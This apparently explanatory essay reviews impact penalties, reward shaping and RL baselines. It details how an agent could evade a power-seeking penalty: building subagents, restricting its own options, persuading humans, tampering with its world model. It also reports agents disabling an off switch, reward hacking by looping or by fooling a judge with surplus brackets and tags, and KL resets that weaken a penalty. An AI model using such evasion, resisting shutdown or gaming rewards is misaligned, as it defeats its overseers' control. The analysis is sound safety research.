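Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, the penalty after each action is

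|V(current state) − V(state if the agent had just done nothing)|

If the agent has just done nothing, the two states are the same and the penalty is zero, whatever the subagent is doing. Once the subagent is running, the agent can remain inactive forever without further penalty. The penalty could apply only to building the subagent.

The agent can build the subagent without changing V. While it assembles the parts, its quickest way to get the red button pressed is still to walk there itself, as if it had paused. It then programs the subagent to wait for two turns and after that to do whatever the agent wants. It attaches the legs last. The wait keeps the subagent from helping or hindering the agent's walk to the red button when the formula measures V, but after those two turns nothing restrains the subagent.

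The general method is to build a subagent committed to helping or hindering the agent just enough to keep V constant if the agent ever pursues the auxiliary goal. The agent never does, so the subagent never has to act on this commitment.

*Appendix*, an earlier post in the same series, shows how much power can escape the penalty in this way. Its corridor has alcoves with squares that permanently give any robot the ability to teleport. A robot can reach the red button only by teleporting, so approaching an alcove raises V and moving away lowers it. With a large enough penalty weight, the agent zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest alcove. If it builds a subagent instead, it can stand still while the subagent walks into an alcove, gains the ability and teleports to the blue button. Building the subagent is worthwhile if the zigzag route would take at least three turns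 longer than the building.

### When rollouts help

Krakovna replied that the stepwise baseline without rollouts misses every delayed effect, whether or not a subagent causes it, so the test should include rollouts. A rollout after the building step simulates a future in which the agent does nothing and the subagent acts. If the subagent would press the red button in this future, the agent incurs a penalty, because no one presses it in the baseline future. The agent therefore avoids the penalty only with subagents that achieve none of the auxiliary goals. Krakovna suggested adding a goal that any active subagent would achieve, such as reaching any state other than the one just before the subagent's creation.

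Armstrong answered that a positive penalty is not enough. A designer who wants useful work has to set the penalty's weight low enough that the agent will accept some penalty. A subagent can adjust its effects on the auxiliary goals more finely than most actions can, and the agent incurs no further penalty once it is idle. Building the subagent might therefore incur less penalty than almost any safe and useful alternative.

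Whether rollouts constrain the subagent also depends on which policy the agent follows in them. Suppose the designer uses idleness for the one-step baseline but another policy for the rollouts, such as patrolling a corridor. The agent can then program the subagent to preserve V while the agent patrols and to act freely once it stops. The rollouts simulate only the patrol, so V appears unchanged. The real agent stands still, so the subagent can detect that it is outside the simulated case.

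This trick fails when the rollouts also assume that the agent does nothing. The simulated agent and the real one then behave alike, so the subagent has to behave in reality as it does in the simulation. Armstrong concludes that designers should use the same policy in both places.

Even then, Krakovna pointed out, building a subagent effectively switches the agent from a stepwise baseline to an inaction baseline for the rest of the episode, and the agent may gain from the switch. On the winding road, a driver measured step by step incurs a penalty for each turn of the wheel. If the agent switches on an autopilot and then sits idle, the autopilot's steering adds no further penalty. Armstrong agreed that the two situations are equivalent, and so examined what an inaction baseline would still prevent.

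### From having a power to using it

Nothing in the grid moves by itself, so under the inaction baseline the comparison value stays at γ⁸ whatever the agent does. The agent can still change the value that the formula compares with this baseline.

Suppose first that the penalty is max(V − γ⁸, 0), which counts only gains in ability. With a high penalty weight, the agent has to stay at least eight steps from the red button. The short route to the blue button passes closer than that, so the agent takes a winding corridor. This takes 28 turns, so with γ = 0.95 the reward is worth 0.24 at the start. A subagent could take the short route in nine turns. If building the subagent takes five turns, the reward is worth 0.49. The agent gains as long as building the subagent takes fewer than 19 turns.

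On the short route, the subagent passes within one step of the red button. If the agent itself stood there, V would be 0.95 and the penalty would be 0.29 times the weight. But V depends on what the agent could bring about, and the agent is still eight steps away, so it incurs no penalty.

This works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent. If the agent could tell the subagent to go south and the subagent obeyed, the agent could get the button pressed in one turn, and V would rise to 0.95. A fully obedient subagent is in effect part of the agent, so the penalty covers it.

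Adding the subagent's own abilities to the formula might solve this problem, but it would require a definition of a subagent. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling past the red button could serve the same purpose as a subagent. The boulder has no alternative policy, so it makes no sense to ask what it could achieve if it pursued the red button.

The subagent is still restricted if the red button lies across the short route. Heading for the button raises V, because the agent could then get it pressed by waiting, so the subagent has to take the long route. A variant of the auxiliary goal shows how narrow this restriction is. If the goal gives its reward only when a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns, the subagent can walk straight across, provided it pauses on the button for one extra turn. The agent still cannot cross without a penalty, because once on the button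 it could choose to stay for an odd number of turns.

Under the penalty, the agent must not become *able* to achieve the auxiliary goal too easily, whereas its subagent only has to avoid *achieving* it. In the corridor with the alcoves, the agent must not learn to teleport, but its subagent may learn as long as it never teleports to the red button. Armstrong compares this weaker rule with the penalty he and Levinstein proposed, which covers changes in a long list of facts about the world and ignores what the agent could do. The weaker rule still prevents some harm, but the attainable utility penalty was meant to stop an agent from gathering power.

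### Why a penalty on losses holds up better

If the penalty counts only losses of ability, the agent has to keep V from falling below its baseline value to avoid the penalty. In a second grid, the agent starts 15 steps from the red button and the subagent has no legs, so the agent would have to give up its own legs. It could then no longer reach the button, so V would fall from γ¹⁵ to zero and the agent would incur a penalty.

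An independent subagent cannot make up for this. V stays at zero unless the subagent heads for the red button. V then rises as the subagent approaches, but the button works only once, so V returns to zero after the press. The agent can avoid the penalty only if the subagent obeys its orders. The agent then keeps the ability that the penalty protects, because it could send the subagent to the red button even though it actually sends it to the blue one.

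Attainable utility penalizes both gains and losses, so the agent has to find an arrangement that causes neither. Armstrong compares this to keeping very little cash in one's pocket while always carrying a bank card. In the grid, the agent could give its legs to a subagent that will go to the red button on command but always takes exactly eight turns to get there. V then stays at γ⁸, and the subagent can do other things in the meantime.

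The results for the three kinds of penalty are:

| What the penalty counts | Does a subagent defeat it under the stepwise baseline, without rollouts? | Does a subagent defeat it under the inaction baseline? |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in facts about the world | Yes | No |
| The agent's losses of ability | Yes | No |
| The agent's gains in ability | Yes | Mostly |

Once the subagent exists, a stepwise baseline with idle rollouts belongs in the right-hand column. Relative reachability, which counts only losses, therefore holds up better than attainable utility. Naiff and Goel caution that subagents let an agent become more powerful, and that a powerful enough agent can have a large effect on the world while keeping every option that relative reachability measures.

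### Restricting one's own options

The subagent is one way to exploit a more general weakness. If a penalty depends on what the agent could do in future, the agent can lower it by restricting its own future actions. In the first grid, suppose the agent can lock its legs so that it can walk but not turn. It can then take the short route past the red button without a penalty, because it can no longer step aside and press the button, which it never meant to do.

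Armstrong's most extreme version puts the agent inside a box within the subagent. The subagent promises to obey the boxed agent in situations that never arise. The pair is effectively the original agent with a weaker penalty.

Naiff and Goel describe two more ways an agent could get around such a rule. It could persuade a human to act for it, which wouldn't require building anything. It could also tamper with its own predictions. The agent's model of the world supplies both the baseline and the estimated effects of its actions, so an agent that altered the model could calculate a low impact even if its actual impact wasn't low. Naiff and Goel think this incentive is stronger than the familiar incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because a distorted model would also help the agent achieve things in the real world.

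Turner took the problem seriously from the start, calling the gap between an agent's measured power and its actual power the main open challenge for impact measures. Turner later redesigned the measure to use the agent's own task instead of auxiliary goals. With an auxiliary goal such as pressing a red button, an agent can keep its measured ability constant while becoming much better at its task. This is impossible when the measured ability is its ability at the task itself. A subagent that really kept the measured ability down would also defeat the agent's purpose in building it.

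Armstrong found a way round this too, building on an observation by another commenter, Ofer. Suppose the agent can finish building a powerful subagent on turn 10. It programs the subagent to hold the agent still for one turn if the subagent is ready on turn 10, but to start work at once if it is ready on turn 11. At each step, the formula compares continuing to build with pausing for a turn. The agent loses one turn either way, to the hold if it continues or to the pause if it doesn't, so its prospects at the task are the same and the formula gives no penalty.

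Turner largely accepted the diagnosis but thought a better design might remove the incentive. Another critic objected that the redesign gives up too much. The agent's task reward is not what people want, and limiting the agent's ability to earn it does nothing to protect a vase. In the AXRP interview, Turner doubted there was a clean way to stop an agent from seeking power while it maximizes an objective.

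Nayebi addresses successors directly instead of relying on the impact penalty to cover them. Nayebi's definition of an agent that accepts correction requires any agent it builds to respect shutdown commands too. A theorem extends the framework's guarantees to agents that create others, and puts an upper limit on the probability of a safety failure when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly. Applying the requirement still depends on being able to recognise a successor, which is the difficulty the boulder illustrates.

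### What the agent has to foresee

These constructions require long-range planning. In the first grid, the agent spends several turns building before it gets any reward, so an agent that looks only a few steps ahead would not begin. The agent also needs an accurate model of how each design for the subagent would change V, since a mistake in the program or in the order of assembly could trigger the penalty. If building uses up resources, the subagent also has to compensate for the resulting loss in V.

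The agent must also be able to carry out the plan. Turner noted that the argument implicitly gives the agent extra actions, such as giving orders and writing programs that respond to the agent's past behaviour. The subagent also has to recognise whether the agent is pursuing an auxiliary goal. In the grid, it can watch which way the agent walks. Armstrong suggests that in a more complicated world, the agent could let the subagent inspect its reasoning.

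A larger set of auxiliary goals makes the subagent's task harder, because it has to keep the agent's ability to achieve each of them steady. Armstrong expects a highly intelligent agent to manage this, since its subagent would also be intelligent and only has to reduce the agent's penalty. Designers may also use only a few auxiliary goals. Turner reported on AXRP that in later experiments in fairly large environments, one auxiliary goal was enough to prevent side effects, which is the easiest case for a subagent.

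Finally, training may never find such a policy. Turner later added a warning to the redesign that it had treated reward functions as if they specified an agent's goals. In Turner's later view, rewards strengthen whatever computations produced the rewarded behaviour. An agent that never built a subagent during training would have received no reward for building one, however low the penalty.

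## When paying for improvement works and when it can be exploited

Reward shaping, like the stepwise impact penalty, uses a baseline that moves with every action an agent takes. But in standard reward shaping, the agent gains nothing by moving it, because the agent later loses whatever reward it got for raising the baseline.

### Paying an agent for progress

Many tasks give a reward only at the end. A robot that starts with random movements may need thousands of attempts before it first reaches a charging point on the far side of a building, and until then it has no reward to learn from. *Reward shaping* adds smaller rewards along the way, usually for getting closer to the goal. Each of these rewards improvement over a baseline, which is the agent's position one step earlier.

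In *potential-based shaping*, the designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), its *potential*. This might be the distance to the goal with a minus sign in front, so that the score rises as the agent gets closer. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding F to the task reward leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer chooses.

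To see why, follow an agent from s₀ through s₁ and s₂ to s₃. Discounted to the start, its three bonuses are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Each middle state appears twice, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum *telescopes* to γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps it is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent has not yet acted when it is in s₀, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. If the final term is zero, every route earns the same total bonus, −Φ(s₀). The average bonus is therefore also −Φ(s₀) when chance affects where the agent goes, so shaping changes every policy's expected return by the same amount and cannot change how the policies rank. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on the theorem, adds that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

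The agent gives back each bonus on its next step. When it enters a state with potential Φ, it receives γΦ. One step later it loses Φ, which is worth γΦ after discounting.

Omitting the factor γ from the formula, which is easy to do, can change the agent's best action. Suppose an agent stands next to a goal that gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode. The agent's present state has a potential of 100, the goal has a potential of 0, and γ is 0.99. Entering the goal yields 50 − 100 = −50. Standing still yields 0.99 × 100 − 100 = −1 per step, for a discounted total of −100 if the agent never moves, so entering is better. If the designer leaves out γ and uses Φ(s′) − Φ(s), standing still yields 0 while entering still yields −50, so the agent does better to wait beside the goal forever.

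Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of shaping can guarantee an unchanged best policy without further knowledge of the environment and its rewards (summarised in Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026, *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*). A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular environment, but the designer has to check.

### The first and last terms

In a task that never ends, the final term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within fixed limits. In a task that ends, the agent never takes the step that would cancel its last reward for improvement.

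*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows the consequence with an agent that chooses between two exits. The task gives a reward of 100 at one exit and nothing at the other. The designer assigns a potential of 1,000 to the worthless exit, 10 to the valuable exit, and 0 to the state before them. With shaping, the agent collects 1,000γ at the worthless exit and 100 + 10γ at the valuable one, so it prefers the worthless exit whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

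The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. The agent then loses, by the end of the episode, any bonus it gained by moving to states with higher potential. Grześ had earlier suggested giving no bonus on the last step, but this fails because the states just before the exits can also have unequal potentials. The rule also applies when a time limit ends the episode. If the agent is in a corridor at that point, the corridor counts as an end state for that episode, although it can keep its usual potential in others.

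If the designer leaves the final term in, the agent is still indifferent between routes to the same final state, but it prefers some final states to others. This is why the distance penalty that Naiff and Goel describe can reward an agent for putting the rescued vase back on the belt. A designer may also leave the term in deliberately. For example, a government that pays a factory to become cleaner wants the payment to depend on how clean the factory ends up.

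The baseline cancels out of the comparison only if the optimizer cannot choose it. A language model that earns a bonus for improving on its own first answer can raise the bonus by writing a poor first answer.

### Paying for gains and ignoring losses

The cancellation also requires the designer to penalize losses at the same rate as they reward gains. Suppose a buyer pays a factory $1 for each unit its output rises above the previous period's. Output starts at 5 units, and there is no discounting.

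| Output over three periods | Payments if losses count | Total | Payments if losses are free | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 5, 0, 0 | 5 | 5, 0, 0 | 5 |
| 10, 0, 10 | 5, −10, 10 | 5 | 5, 0, 10 | 15 |

When losses carry no penalty, the buyer pays three times as much for the second pattern and receives 20 units instead of 30. In general, a scheme that pays only for gains pays the net improvement plus the sum of all losses along the way. Each further drop to 0 and recovery to 10 adds 10 to the payment. The factory forgoes 10 units of output each time, so it gains from the tactic if its ordinary profit is less than 1 per unit.

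Unlike a worker facing the ratchet effect, the factory lowers its output in order to collect for raising it again.

The best-known case in reinforcement learning comes from a bicycle simulation. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) tried to train an agent to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. Each lap of a 20-metre-radius circle brings the bicycle 40 metres closer to a distant goal and then takes it 40 metres further away, so the agent earned the reward for approaching on every lap without a penalty for riding back.

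Klassen's slides illustrate the problem with a row of states and a reward of 100 for reaching the goal at one end. Each step gives a reward of −1, so moving forward and back totals −2. If the designer adds 3 for each forward step, the same loop totals +1, and an agent that doesn't discount future rewards does better by repeating it forever than by collecting the 100. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each backward step, the loop totals −2 again.

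Agents can exploit measures other than distance in the same way. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) cites a soccer robot that earned a reward for touching the ball and learned to stand beside the ball and vibrate. The robot lost no reward when it broke contact, so it could collect the same reward many times a second.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested the two bonus rules directly, using the same straight-line distance to the goal in both. One rule used the potential formula, and the other rewarded gains and ignored losses. Their agent moved on a nine-by-nine grid and could see only nearby squares. It had to find the only gap in a wall or, in a second task, in a line of lava.

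None of the 20 agents trained with the gains-only bonus learned either task. When they took their preferred moves, they looped in more than 99 percent of test episodes. Looping was attractive because, by the paper's calculation, moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares was worth up to about 2.0 after discounting, roughly as much as reaching the goal. With the potential formula, all ten agents learned the wall task and seven of ten learned the lava task.

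### What shaping does to learning

The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent may take a long time to find or never find. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, report a result by Wiewiora that explains how shaping helps the search. A fixed potential has the same effect on learning as giving the agent initial estimates of how good each state is. A potential that matches each state's true value under the best policy would leave the agent almost nothing to learn, while a misleading one gives it errors to correct.

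Adding a constant to every potential does not change which policy is best, apart from small effects at a time limit, but it can change how fast the agent learns. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that the effect of shaping depends on the agent's initial estimates and the size of the task rewards, and they derive how a constant shift can make shaping more effective.

The rule that the potential must be zero at the end of an episode can create a larger bonus for failing than for moving towards the goal. In Khabibullaev and Dandekar's grid, potentials were negative everywhere except at the end, where they were zero. Falling into lava ended the episode, so it raised the potential to zero. Halfway along the path, a step into lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12.

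Over a whole episode, the discounted bonus is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never the best policy. An agent early in training has not yet learned this. In the first 500,000 steps, agents with the wider field of view died in 22.5 percent of episodes without shaping and 53.3 percent with the straight-line potential.

A potential based on distance along the shortest open route, instead of straight through obstacles, raised final success on the lava task from 76 percent without shaping to 93 percent. The straight-line version brought no clear benefit.

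Even the shortest-route potential sometimes failed. On the wall task with a narrower field of view, three of the ten agents trained with it never learned, while all ten unshaped agents did. In the failed runs, an episode that ran out of time collected more total undiscounted reward than one that reached the goal. The researchers suspected this was the cause and shifted the potential so that reaching the goal collected more, but two of ten agents still failed. These were small tasks with few runs, and the cause remains unknown.

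### Potentials that change over time

A designer may want to change the potential while the agent is acting, for example to lower the score of a room once the agent has searched it. In 2012, Devlin and Kudenko, in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, extended the guarantee to such cases. The bonus becomes

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s and t′ is the time at which it arrives in s′. The agent repays the potential that applied when it arrived, even if the designer has since changed it. The middle terms still cancel in pairs, so the potential can change in any way during the episode.

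If the designer instead subtracts a state's potential at the time the agent leaves, the exploit returns. Suppose a hall always has a potential of 0 and γ is 1. A laboratory has a potential of 10 when the agent enters, and the designer lowers it to 2 after the agent arrives. The agent gains 10 for entering and loses 2 for leaving, so it keeps 8. If the laboratory's potential later recovers to 10, the agent can go back and collect another 8. Under Devlin and Kudenko's formula, the agent would lose 10 for leaving. If it stayed in the laboratory while the potential fell, it would lose 8 then and 2 on leaving.

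The same algebra holds even if the agent controls the changes in potential. Suppose it can raise the laboratory's potential from 10 to 1,000 by leaving equipment there. It earns 10 for entering and 990 for raising the potential, then loses 1,000 when it leaves, so its total is still zero. The agent can gain only by affecting the first or last term, so the potential has to be zero at the end of the episode. In a task without an end, the potential must also stay within fixed limits, because otherwise the agent could keep earning reward by raising it and never lose that reward.

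Adamczyk and colleagues instead study a potential that stays fixed within an episode but changes as training proceeds. It equals the agent's current estimate of a state's value multiplied by a constant, η. They prove that when the estimates are stored in a simple table, the estimates converge and the potential lowers the value of every action in a given state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. The proof requires η to be between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). This upper limit is never above 1, and at γ = 0.99 it is about 0.005. In tests on 40 Atari video games, the best overall value of η was about 2. The method sped up learning at that setting, but the proof does not cover it.

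Another extension lets the potential depend on the action as well as the state. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives the shaping reward as γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The sum still telescopes, but the term left at the beginning, −Φ(s₀, a₀), depends on the agent's first action, so shaping lowers the value of some actions more than others. To choose correctly, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to each action's value before comparing them.

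### The baseline in policy-gradient training

A similar condition applies to a *baseline* in a narrower technical sense, a number that a training algorithm subtracts from each reward before it updates a model. *Policy-gradient* algorithms let the model try an action and then adjust its parameters to make that action more or less probable. For an action a with reward r(a), the update is proportional to

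(r(a) − b) × ∇log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a, b is the baseline, and ∇log π(a) is the direction to move the parameters to increase that probability. Actions that score above the baseline become more probable, and those that score below it become less probable.

If b does not depend on the action, it has no effect on the average update. Its average contribution is b multiplied by

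Σ π(a) × ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇(Σ π(a)) = ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the identity ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a). The rest follows because the probabilities always add up to 1, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

Suppose a policy has one parameter and chooses between actions A and B with equal probability. ∇log π is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, so a positive update makes A more probable. The reward is 3 for A and 1 for B.

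| Number subtracted | Update after A | Update after B | Average update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| 2 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| 100 | −48.5 | +49.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 for A, 0 for B | 0 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The first three rows have the same average. A good baseline only reduces the noise. With 2 subtracted, every update points in the right direction, but with 100 subtracted, the algorithm needs many trials before the errors average out.

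In the last row, the baseline depends on the action, and training moves the policy towards B, the worse choice. The algorithm can correct this by adding back the average of b(a) × ∇log π(a), which is 0.75 here and returns the average update to +0.5. An action-dependent baseline can be useful if it predicts rewards well enough to reduce noise, but only with this correction.

The baseline may depend on the situation the model acts in, since that is fixed before the model chooses. It may also change as the model improves. In language-model training, the baseline is often a *critic*, a second network that predicts the reward from the prompt and the text so far. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) write in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* that a critic reduces the variance of the updates and assigns credit more precisely to individual tokens, the small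 pieces of text that a model produces one at a time. A critic also uses a lot of memory.

### Comparing answers with their group

Many recent systems for training reasoning models save this memory by not using a critic. The usual alternative, according to Besta and colleagues, is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm uses their average reward as the baseline. If the average is 0.25, an answer that earns 1 scores 0.75, and one that earns 0 scores −0.25.

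The model produces this baseline itself, but on average it cannot gain by writing some bad answers to make the others look good. The algorithm credits each answer only for its own score, not for lowering the average that the others have to beat. A bad answer receives a negative score, which makes such answers less probable. If the model were instead rewarded for the total of the scores, it would have no incentive to improve, because the scores in a group always add up to zero.

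This argument assumes that the model writes each answer independently. If one answer could influence another, for example through files that both can edit, an answer that damaged the others would tend to lower the average. The baseline would then depend on the answer being scored, and the baseline's contribution would no longer cancel.

In a group of eight, each answer's own reward makes up one-eighth of the average used as the baseline, so subtracting that average shrinks the expected update to seven-eighths of its proper size without changing its direction. An algorithm can avoid the shrinkage by comparing each answer with the average of the other seven.

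GRPO usually also divides each score by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of their spread, and this step does introduce a bias. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect answer earns 0. In a group of eight with four correct answers, the standard deviation is 0.5, so dividing by it doubles every score. With only one correct answer, the standard deviation is about 0.33, so every score roughly triples. The division therefore increases the influence on training of prompts that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, relative to prompts that it gets right half the time.

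For large groups, if the model answers a prompt correctly with probability p, the division multiplies that prompt's expected update by 1/√(p(1 − p)). This factor is 2 when p is 50 percent and about 10 when p is 1 percent. In effect, the algorithm then maximizes the average of 2 × arcsin(√p) over prompts instead of the average of p. Raising one prompt's success rate from 1 to 2 percent therefore counts for slightly more than raising another's from 50 to 54 percent. For any one prompt, a higher success rate is still better, so the distortion matters only when improving on some prompts makes the model worse on others.

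## Experiments with trained agents

Whether a trained agent finds the moves a rule rewards depends on the training method and on how much the agent's actions can affect the baseline. In the experiments below, the baseline ranges from a perfect simulation that the agent's actions could not affect to an answer the model itself had just written.

### Gridworlds with a perfect simulator

In a later version of their 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested the conveyor-belt examples with agents in small grids. The agents learned by tabular Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every state and updates it from experience. The researchers combined the starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines with three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility and the cruder unreachability, which measures only how hard it is to get back to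 the baseline.

Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes. It took random actions to explore, less and less often over the first 9,000 episodes and never in the last 1,000. A performance function hidden from the agent scored its behaviour by what the designer intended. The published scores are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds, scaled so that 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the unwanted behaviour.

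For each penalty, the researchers tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one with the best hidden score. In practice, designers have no hidden score to tune against, so the good results are best cases. A score of 0 means that even the best of the eight weights failed.

| Test and measure | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi: relative reachability or attainable utility | 0 (takes the dish) | High | High |
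| Vase: relative reachability, discounted | High | 0 (puts the vase back) | High |
| Box: relative reachability or attainable utility | High | High | High |
| Off switch: same two measures, losses only | Leaves it alone | Disables it | No result |
| Off switch: same two measures, gains and losses | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | No result |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 on the sushi test and 0.98 on the vase test. Agents penalized against the wrong baseline did worse, because they learned the interference or offsetting that the theory predicts.

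In the box test, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest route pushes it into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. A slightly longer route pushes it sideways, and the agent can later push it back. Without a penalty, the agent scored 0. Penalties based on relative reachability and attainable utility raised the score to nearly 1 under every baseline, while a penalty based on unreachability left it at 0. Unreachability gives both routes the maximum penalty, because either push leaves the agent on the other side of the box and makes the exact starting position unreachable.

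In the off-switch test, a switch ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables it. Under the inaction baseline, agents disabled the switch when their penalty counted only losses, but not when it also counted gains. The likely reason is that staying on counts as a gain, which is the explanation Turner and colleagues gave for the factory robot that hides. The pattern did not hold in another off-switch test, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

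Krakovna and colleagues had no stepwise result for the off switch because their rollout calculations assumed a deterministic environment. Turner and colleagues tested that combination in a parallel comparison. The two groups' findings were similar overall, but they disagreed about how the starting-state baseline affects the off switch. Turner's later experiments used SafeLife, a larger game in which patterns on the grid keep evolving on their own. In those experiments, a single auxiliary goal was enough to prevent side effects.

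In the tests by Krakovna and colleagues, a perfect model of the environment calculated what would happen if the agent did nothing. No agent could corrupt that model or feed it false data. The agents that failed did so by changing the environment to bring it closer to the baseline, without altering the baseline itself, so the tests demonstrate interference and offsetting but not tampering. The grids also contained no parts for a second robot and no way for an agent to lock its own legs, so the tests could not show whether a trained agent would discover Armstrong's subagent strategy.

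The agents influenced one input to the penalty, the estimate of which states could be reached from which. They based this estimate on the moves they had made, and treated one state as unreachable from another until they had found a route between the two. An agent would therefore have incurred no penalty for destroying a route it had never discovered. The fixed exploration schedule gave the agents little opportunity to avoid penalties this way, but an agent that chose what to explore would have more.

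### A penalty that leaves a person in a vat

A later gridworld experiment shows what an impact penalty does when the default is bad. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* takes its setting from a Chinese story about Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step. It can smash any vat next to it, and some vats have a person inside.

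The researchers trained agents with and without a penalty for side effects, and with and without an "empathy" reward. The empathy reward uses the agent's own experience of being trapped in a vat to estimate how well another agent is doing. In one layout, an occupied vat stands on the shortest route to the goal.

| What the agent optimized | Vats left intact | People rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 1.3% | 98.7% |
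| Task reward and side-effect penalty | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Task reward and empathy reward | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| All three | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The agent with only a task reward rescued people by accident, because it smashed whatever stood on its shortest route. When the occupied vat was off that route, it rescued nobody. Adding the penalty ended the accidental rescues. If the agent had done nothing, the person would have stayed in the vat, so the agent incurred no penalty for leaving them there but did incur one for smashing the vat.

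The penalty worked as intended when all the vats were empty, raising the share of intact vats from 3.8 to 99.5 percent on the simplest layout. It had much less effect on the four layouts with a trapped person, where adding it to the empathy reward changed that share by at most about four percentage points, and the largest change was a decrease.

### Distance from a reference policy

Developers of language models also use an impact penalty. After training a model on a large body of text, they often train it further on a reward that stands in for what they want. This reward commonly comes from a *reward model*, a second network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones. The scores are imperfect, and a model trained hard enough to maximize them can find answers that score well but are not good.

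The usual safeguard is a penalty for departing from a *reference policy*, normally the model as it was before this stage of training. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL, measures the departure:

KL(π; π_ref) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a)/π_ref(a))

The sum runs over all possible answers a to a prompt, π(a) is the probability that the model in training gives answer a, π_ref(a) is the reference policy's probability for the same answer, and the logarithm is natural. KL is zero when the two models behave identically. It becomes large when the trained model often gives answers that the reference would rarely give. Training then maximizes

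average reward − β × KL(π; π_ref)

This is the penalty formula again, with the original model as a starting-state baseline.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured the benefits and drawbacks of this penalty. They trained small open models on school mathematics problems and used another small language model to judge the answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 37.5 percent of the test problems before training and 1.9 percent after training without a penalty. In this set-up, models learned to get better ratings from the judge by adding surplus brackets and made-up formatting tags. With the KL penalty, the same model reached 55.5 percent.

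The researchers also replaced the judge with a program that compared each answer with the correct one. This made the reward hard to exploit, and the penalty mostly hurt the model's performance. A model with half a billion parameters reached 52.1 percent without the penalty and 44.2 percent with it.

### Moving the reference during training

A fixed reference limits how much a model can learn, so some developers periodically replace it with the latest model and continue training. Each replacement resets the measured departure to zero.

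The total effect follows from the solution to a single stage. For a given reference, let

π*(a) = π_ref(a) × exp(R(a)/β) / Z

where R(a) is the reward for answer a, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting π* into the training objective gives

average reward − β × KL(π; π_ref) = β × log Z − β × KL(π; π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on the model. The second is optimal only when the model equals π*, which makes KL(π; π*) zero. A stage that runs to completion therefore multiplies each answer's probability by exp(R(a)/β) and rescales.

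The next stage starts from that result and multiplies by exp(R(a)/β) again. After k stages, the factor is

exp(R(a)/β)ᵏ = exp(kR(a)/β) = exp(R(a)/(β/k))

A single stage with the original reference and a weight of β/k gives exactly the same factor, so ten resets of this kind weaken the penalty roughly as much as dividing its weight by ten.

For example, the original model might give two answers to a prompt equally often, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. If β is 1, each stage multiplies the odds of the better answer by e, or about 2.72.

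| Stage | Probability of the better answer | KL from the current reference | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.03 | 0.50 |

The measured departure shrinks at every stage while the model moves further from where it began. The three departures add up to 0.21, less than half of the true distance. With enough stages, the model gives the highest-scoring answer nearly every time, whatever the value of β. The same drift occurs in the reservoir whose volume may rise by 1 percent per action.

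The drift would be harmless if the reward were accurate, but the formula suggests that with a flawed reward, resets should cause as much trouble as a weaker penalty. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on summarizing Reddit posts. They used a large reward model as a stand-in for the true reward and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then trained language models to optimize the smaller models' scores, and used the large model to measure how often the resulting summaries beat the reference summaries.

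| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

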